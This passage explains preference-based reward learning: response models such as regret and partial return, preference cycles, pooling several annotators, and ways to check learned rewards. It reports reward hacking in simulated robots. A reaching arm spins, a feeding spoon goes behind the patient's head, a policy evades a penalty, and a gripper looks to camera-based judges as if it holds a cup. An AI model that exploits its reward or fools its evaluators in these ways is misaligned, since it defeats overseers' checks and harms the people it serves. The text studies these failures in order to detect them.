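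A more direct test used only pairs whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount. People's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had improved by the end of the clip (correlations of about 0.3 or more, p < .0001). In other tasks, a designer can check whether answers vary systematically with something the response model leaves out, which would show that the model is wrong.

With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs purely to improve the partial-return model's results. Without those pairs, that model did worse than random driving.

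Partial return has another weakness when a task can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every move changes the van's reward per move from −1 to 1. Clips of equal length still differ by the same amount, so no answer changes, but the van now does best by never arriving. If a machine delays or never finishes even though its learned reward predicts comparisons well, this may be the fault. Making every episode the same length avoids the problem. The regret model also avoids it, because a change in the best way to act changes the regret of each clip. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine the best behaviour, while unlimited answers based on partial return may not.

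The regret model requires more computation because the learner has to calculate V for every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated V using a set of policies computed in advance. The regret model also assumes that people recognize good performance, which is doubtful in unfamiliar tasks.

### Training people to fit the model

A designer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this in the delivery game. They showed people the partial return or regret of each clip, taught them to work it out themselves, or reworded the question. For example, to encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

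| Method | Target model | People in the group | Answers moved towards the target | Better learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No |
| Teach the calculation | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
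| Teach it, then switch to a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the number is impractical because it requires the true reward. Teaching them to calculate it works without the true reward but is demanding. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating in the new game than those who had learned partial return, and their answers fitted the regret model no better than those of untrained people. Their answers still produced a better reward, but this may be due to chance, since each group had ten people and the learned rewards were compared by eye.

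Rewording a question is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers tried a question meant to make people consider where the van ended up. The question moved people's answers significantly towards the regret model, which was not the target.

In the new game, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. So when the learner can compute regret, it seems easier to assume that people judge by regret than to train them to judge by partial return. But all the participants had learned the true reward beforehand, so the study does not show whether training in partial return distorts people's answers about their own tastes.

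### How far an error spreads

No response model describes people exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations, not comparisons. They prove that when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still lead the learner to badly wrong reward parameters. But the proof relies on a person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which no ordinary human bias would cause.

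Their second result is more encouraging. It applies if the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c in every direction of the reward parameters, both for the real person and for the model. Then

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence measures how differently the person and the model assign probabilities to actions. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the response model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

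For comparisons, a similar bound would depend on the queries. For each query, the logistic formula curves only along the difference in features between the two options. If no query tests lane-keeping separately from the other features, the curvature is zero in some direction, so c is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of a natural bias causing a large error. A short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted but makes random errors concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions of this kind did much more damage than the irrationality itself, which a learner with the right model of the person could allow for.

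The learner may also have inaccurate data about what happened in the clip. If a robot's sensors misplace a cup, the learner computes the wrong features for a trajectory that the person saw correctly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates this error from the error caused by having too few answers. Collecting more answers reduces only the second error.

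### Preferences that form a cycle

A single score puts all options in one order. If drive A scores higher than B and B higher than C, the model predicts that people will prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, explains that people's preferences can violate this order when different attributes decide different comparisons.

Suppose a passenger prefers the faster of two drives, unless their average speeds differ by less than 2 metres per second, in which case they prefer the one with the wider gap. Drives A, B and C average 20, 21.5 and 23 metres per second and leave gaps of 12, 11 and 10 metres. The passenger picks A over B and B over C because of the gap, but C over A because of the speed. If they make each of these choices 90% of the time, and each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting rewards for the three drives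 are equal. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, even though the passenger has a consistent preference within each one.

An uneven cycle can even reverse which of two groups of responses appears better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}. Response b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. The log-odds, averaged over pairs with one response from each group, favour the first group, but the fitted Bradley–Terry reward gives the second group the higher average.

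The review describes a remedy from Munos and colleagues, who model the preference for each pair directly and treat the choice of behaviour as a two-player game, aiming for behaviour that no alternative beats more than half the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a policy can win often and still earn a low average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 0, while another earns 2 80% of the time and −10 otherwise. Under the logistic model, the second policy wins about 70% of comparisons, although its average reward is −0.4. A method that counts wins can therefore accept rare disasters. The paper shows how to avoid this by learning the difference in reward for each pair instead of the probability of winning, provided people answer according to the logistic model.

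### One score for several people

When a learner combines answers from several people, the reward it learns may not represent any of them. Suppose six people slightly prefer a fast drive, by 0.5 units of reward, and four strongly prefer a gentle one, by 3 units. The first group picks the fast drive 62% of the time and the second group 5%. If everyone answers equally often, the fast drive wins 39% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward puts the gentle drive ahead by 0.44. A majority vote would choose the fast drive, while averaging the ten people's own rewards would put the gentle drive ahead by 0.9.

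If the six people who like speed each answer three times as many questions as the others, the fast drive wins 52% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though nobody's tastes have changed. The reward depends on who answers, how often and how consistently, as well as on what they want. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, therefore treats whose preferences to learn as a question of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

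Pooling people's answers can also create cycles even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three people rank the drives A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A pooling problem shows up when people agree with their own earlier answers but not with one another. To detect it, the learner has to record who gave each answer. It can then fit a separate reward for each person or group. Without those records, it may need rankings instead of pairwise choices to separate the groups.

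### Rewards that rest on the wrong features

The clips can mislead even with one person and a correct response model. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network rewards for three simulated robot tasks. A program used the true reward to label 52,326 comparisons per task for training. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

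| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most clips showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth scores higher than one 20 centimetres away, whether the reward depends on distance to the mouth or on position along a front-to-back line. The network learned to reward position. This made little difference in the clips, but a robot that optimizes position pushes the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

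In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement had been slightly more common in the better clips, and spinning let the arm move far faster than it did in any of them. The learned reward gave the spinning policy a score of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the optimizer.

The clearest sign of a spurious feature is that, as the machine optimizes the reward, its predicted score rises well above that of behaviour known to be good while its actual behaviour gets worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem *reward confusion* and compares it to a failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

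Tien and colleagues found several conditions that make the problem worse:

- *Irrelevant inputs.* Removing joint angles and speeds from the inputs greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was also a necessary one.
- *Noisy answers.* Two kinds of imperfect simulated person produced rewards that were at least as accurate on new comparisons as those from a perfect one, but far worse when optimized.
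- *Missing information.* When the reward network could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled its contents. A policy with the same limited view but the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time.

More data and larger networks did not solve the scratching task. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance dramatically, so the difficulty was learning that concept from raw measurements. The researchers also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the range of behaviour in the clips, but it learned to get around the penalty and performed even worse.

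In these experiments, the learner received all its comparisons before it trained a policy. Asking about new behaviour as the policy trains should help, since a person shown the spinning arm would reject it, but it can also hide the fault in the reward instead of removing it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward and a policy together on a simulated running task, then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The longer the first policy had trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran and the worse the new policy ran.

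The number of comparisons was the same in every case. With longer training, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the comparisons probably gave little information about the clumsy movements of a policy that is just starting to learn. Methods that take queries only from a policy's recent behaviour may carry the same risk. In a separate test in a small two-room world, averaging five reward networks eliminated the failures, because the networks' errors in places without data partly cancelled out. Both tests used simple tasks and clips labelled by a program, so neither remedy is certain to work on a larger scale.

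### Checks, from weakest to strongest

#### Repeating a question

The simplest check is to ask some questions twice, well apart and with the two clips swapped between left and right. Someone who always picks the clip on the left will then contradict themselves. If a person gives the same answer on a share a of the repeats, and their errors are independent, no reward can predict their answers to those questions with an expected accuracy above

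(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a person gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked a question twice, a learned reward can predict at most 89% of their answers. A reward that predicts 87% is close to that limit, but it would have room to improve if the person agreed with themselves 98% of the time.

A person's answers can be consistent even when the learner uses the wrong model of how that person chooses, so passing this test does not validate the model. For example, someone who always judges by regret will pass even if the learner's model is based on partial return.

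#### Predicting new answers

Accuracy on held-out comparisons tests the response model and the reward together, and it can be measured with real people. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, note that the result depends on which comparisons the test contains. This was a serious problem in the experiments of Tien and colleagues, where the test clips came from the same kind of behaviour as the training clips and so could not show how the reward would score other behaviour. One set of rewards with 99.5% accuracy on new comparisons led to worse behaviour than another set with 98.5%.

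Wilde and colleagues also used log-likelihood, which measures the probability the learner assigned to each answer and so penalizes overconfident mistakes. They consider it better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single reward, because its value can't be directly interpreted in terms of behaviour. Either measure is more useful if the test includes clips of the machine optimizing the learned reward, where a spurious feature is most likely to show.

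#### Comparing the weights with the truth

In simulation, the researcher knows the true weights and can compute weight alignment. This measure doesn't depend on a particular set of test questions, but it can overstate or understate how well the learned reward guides behaviour.

Suppose the features are road speed, engine speed and the gap to the next car, and the car has a single gear. Engine speed is then always proportional to road speed, so in suitable units those two features have the same value in every drive.

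| Weights | Road speed | Engine speed | Gap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Learned, first case | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Learned, second case | −1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.21 |

The weights on road speed and engine speed add up to 0.8 in every row, so all three reward functions give the same score to any given drive. The car behaves identically under all three, although alignment is low in one case and negative in the other. No comparison between drives in this car could distinguish the three functions. If someone then uses the learned weights in a car with several gears, where road speed no longer determines engine speed, the car may race its engine in a low gear.

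Wilde and Alonso-Mora show the opposite failure. A simulated robot had to trade off the length of its path against the jerkiness of its motion, with true weights of (0.5, 0.5). Two estimates of these weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both had an alignment of 0.98. For one goal, the robot lost 0.08 units of reward compared with the best path when it used the first estimate, and 0.52 when it used the second. For a different goal, it lost 0.17 with the first and nothing with the second. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that without further assumptions, an alignment below 1, however high, does not limit how much reward the machine can lose, and that near-perfect reward in one scenario does not guarantee any particular share of the best reward in another.

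Such cases could be rare, so they measured how common the problem was. For three tasks, they drew random sets of weights, treated some as true and others as estimates, and computed the reward each estimate would yield, as a share of the best possible. The table gives average correlations.

| Task | Alignment and reward in the same scenario | Reward in one scenario and in another |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | 0.41 | 0.44 |
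| Driving | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Alignment only weakly predicted reward in all three tasks. Reward transferred well between scenarios only when the robot served drinks, and even there the correlation was sometimes negative. In the earlier driving experiments on maximum regret, the loss in one scenario predicted the loss in another much better. The weights in those experiments were learned, while Wilde and Alonso-Mora used random ones, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of error that remain after learning. Both results are a reason to test a reward in several scenarios.

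Neural-network rewards have no fixed list of weights to compare. *STARC*, a post on measuring the distance between rewards, explains why subtracting one reward from another is also unsatisfactory. Doubling a reward, for example, can produce a large difference without changing the best behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance called EPIC that avoids this problem and doesn't require training a policy. A small EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards predicts that optimizing the learned reward will lose little true reward.

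The result depends on which states the researcher uses to compute the distance. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the truth than rewards learned from perfect answers when they used states from the training clips. When they used states the trained policies visited, the order reversed. EPIC also needs the true reward, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out, so on its own it is little help outside simulation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that instead compares the reward's ranking of trajectory distributions with a person's preferences.

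#### Watching the resulting behaviour

The most direct check is to optimize the reward and show people what the machine does. Optimization favors whatever the reward overvalues, so it exposes mistakes that don't show up in ordinary clips. Sadigh and colleagues did this in 2017 by having people rate drives planned with the learned weights and with altered versions of them. Raters should not know which version they are watching.

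Such a test should use scenarios that did not appear in the queries. If somebody will later use the reward to train other machines, the test should also include a policy trained from scratch on the frozen reward, because the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward may overstate the reward's quality. An early version of the test can run in a simulator, where a bad reward does no damage. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* recommends inspecting the reward even before the simulator test, by changing its inputs and mapping which of them most affect its output. Tien and colleagues used such maps to find that the reaching reward rose with joint speed.

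Poor behaviour can also come from a poor optimizer. To tell whether the reward or the optimizer is at fault, the researcher can use the learned reward to score both the machine's behaviour and a good demonstration. If the machine's behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the demonstration scores higher, the optimizer has failed to find behaviour that the reward favours.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the training signal and the test tend to fail together when both rely on human approval. For example, a robot's gripper may be in front of a cup but look, from the camera's angle, as if it is holding the cup. The people who answer the queries and the people who judge the result will then make the same mistake. The judges should therefore have information that the people answering the queries lacked, such as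 a second camera view or a measurement of whether the cup left the table.
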